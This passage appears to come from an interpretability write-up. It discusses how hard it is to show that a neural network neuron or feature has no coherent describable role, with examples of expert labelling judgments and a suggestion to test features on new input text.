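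Showing that the neuron itself has no single describable job is much harder, because "no coherent pattern" may only mean that nobody has found the pattern yet. One expert rejected the description "missing" for a feature because few examples seemed to match, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Someone who couldn't read Base64 or Bengali would probably have found no coherent pattern in Cammarata's "pr" neuron. Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature fired, which would let a researcher test a suspected pattern instead of searching the same 20 examples again.
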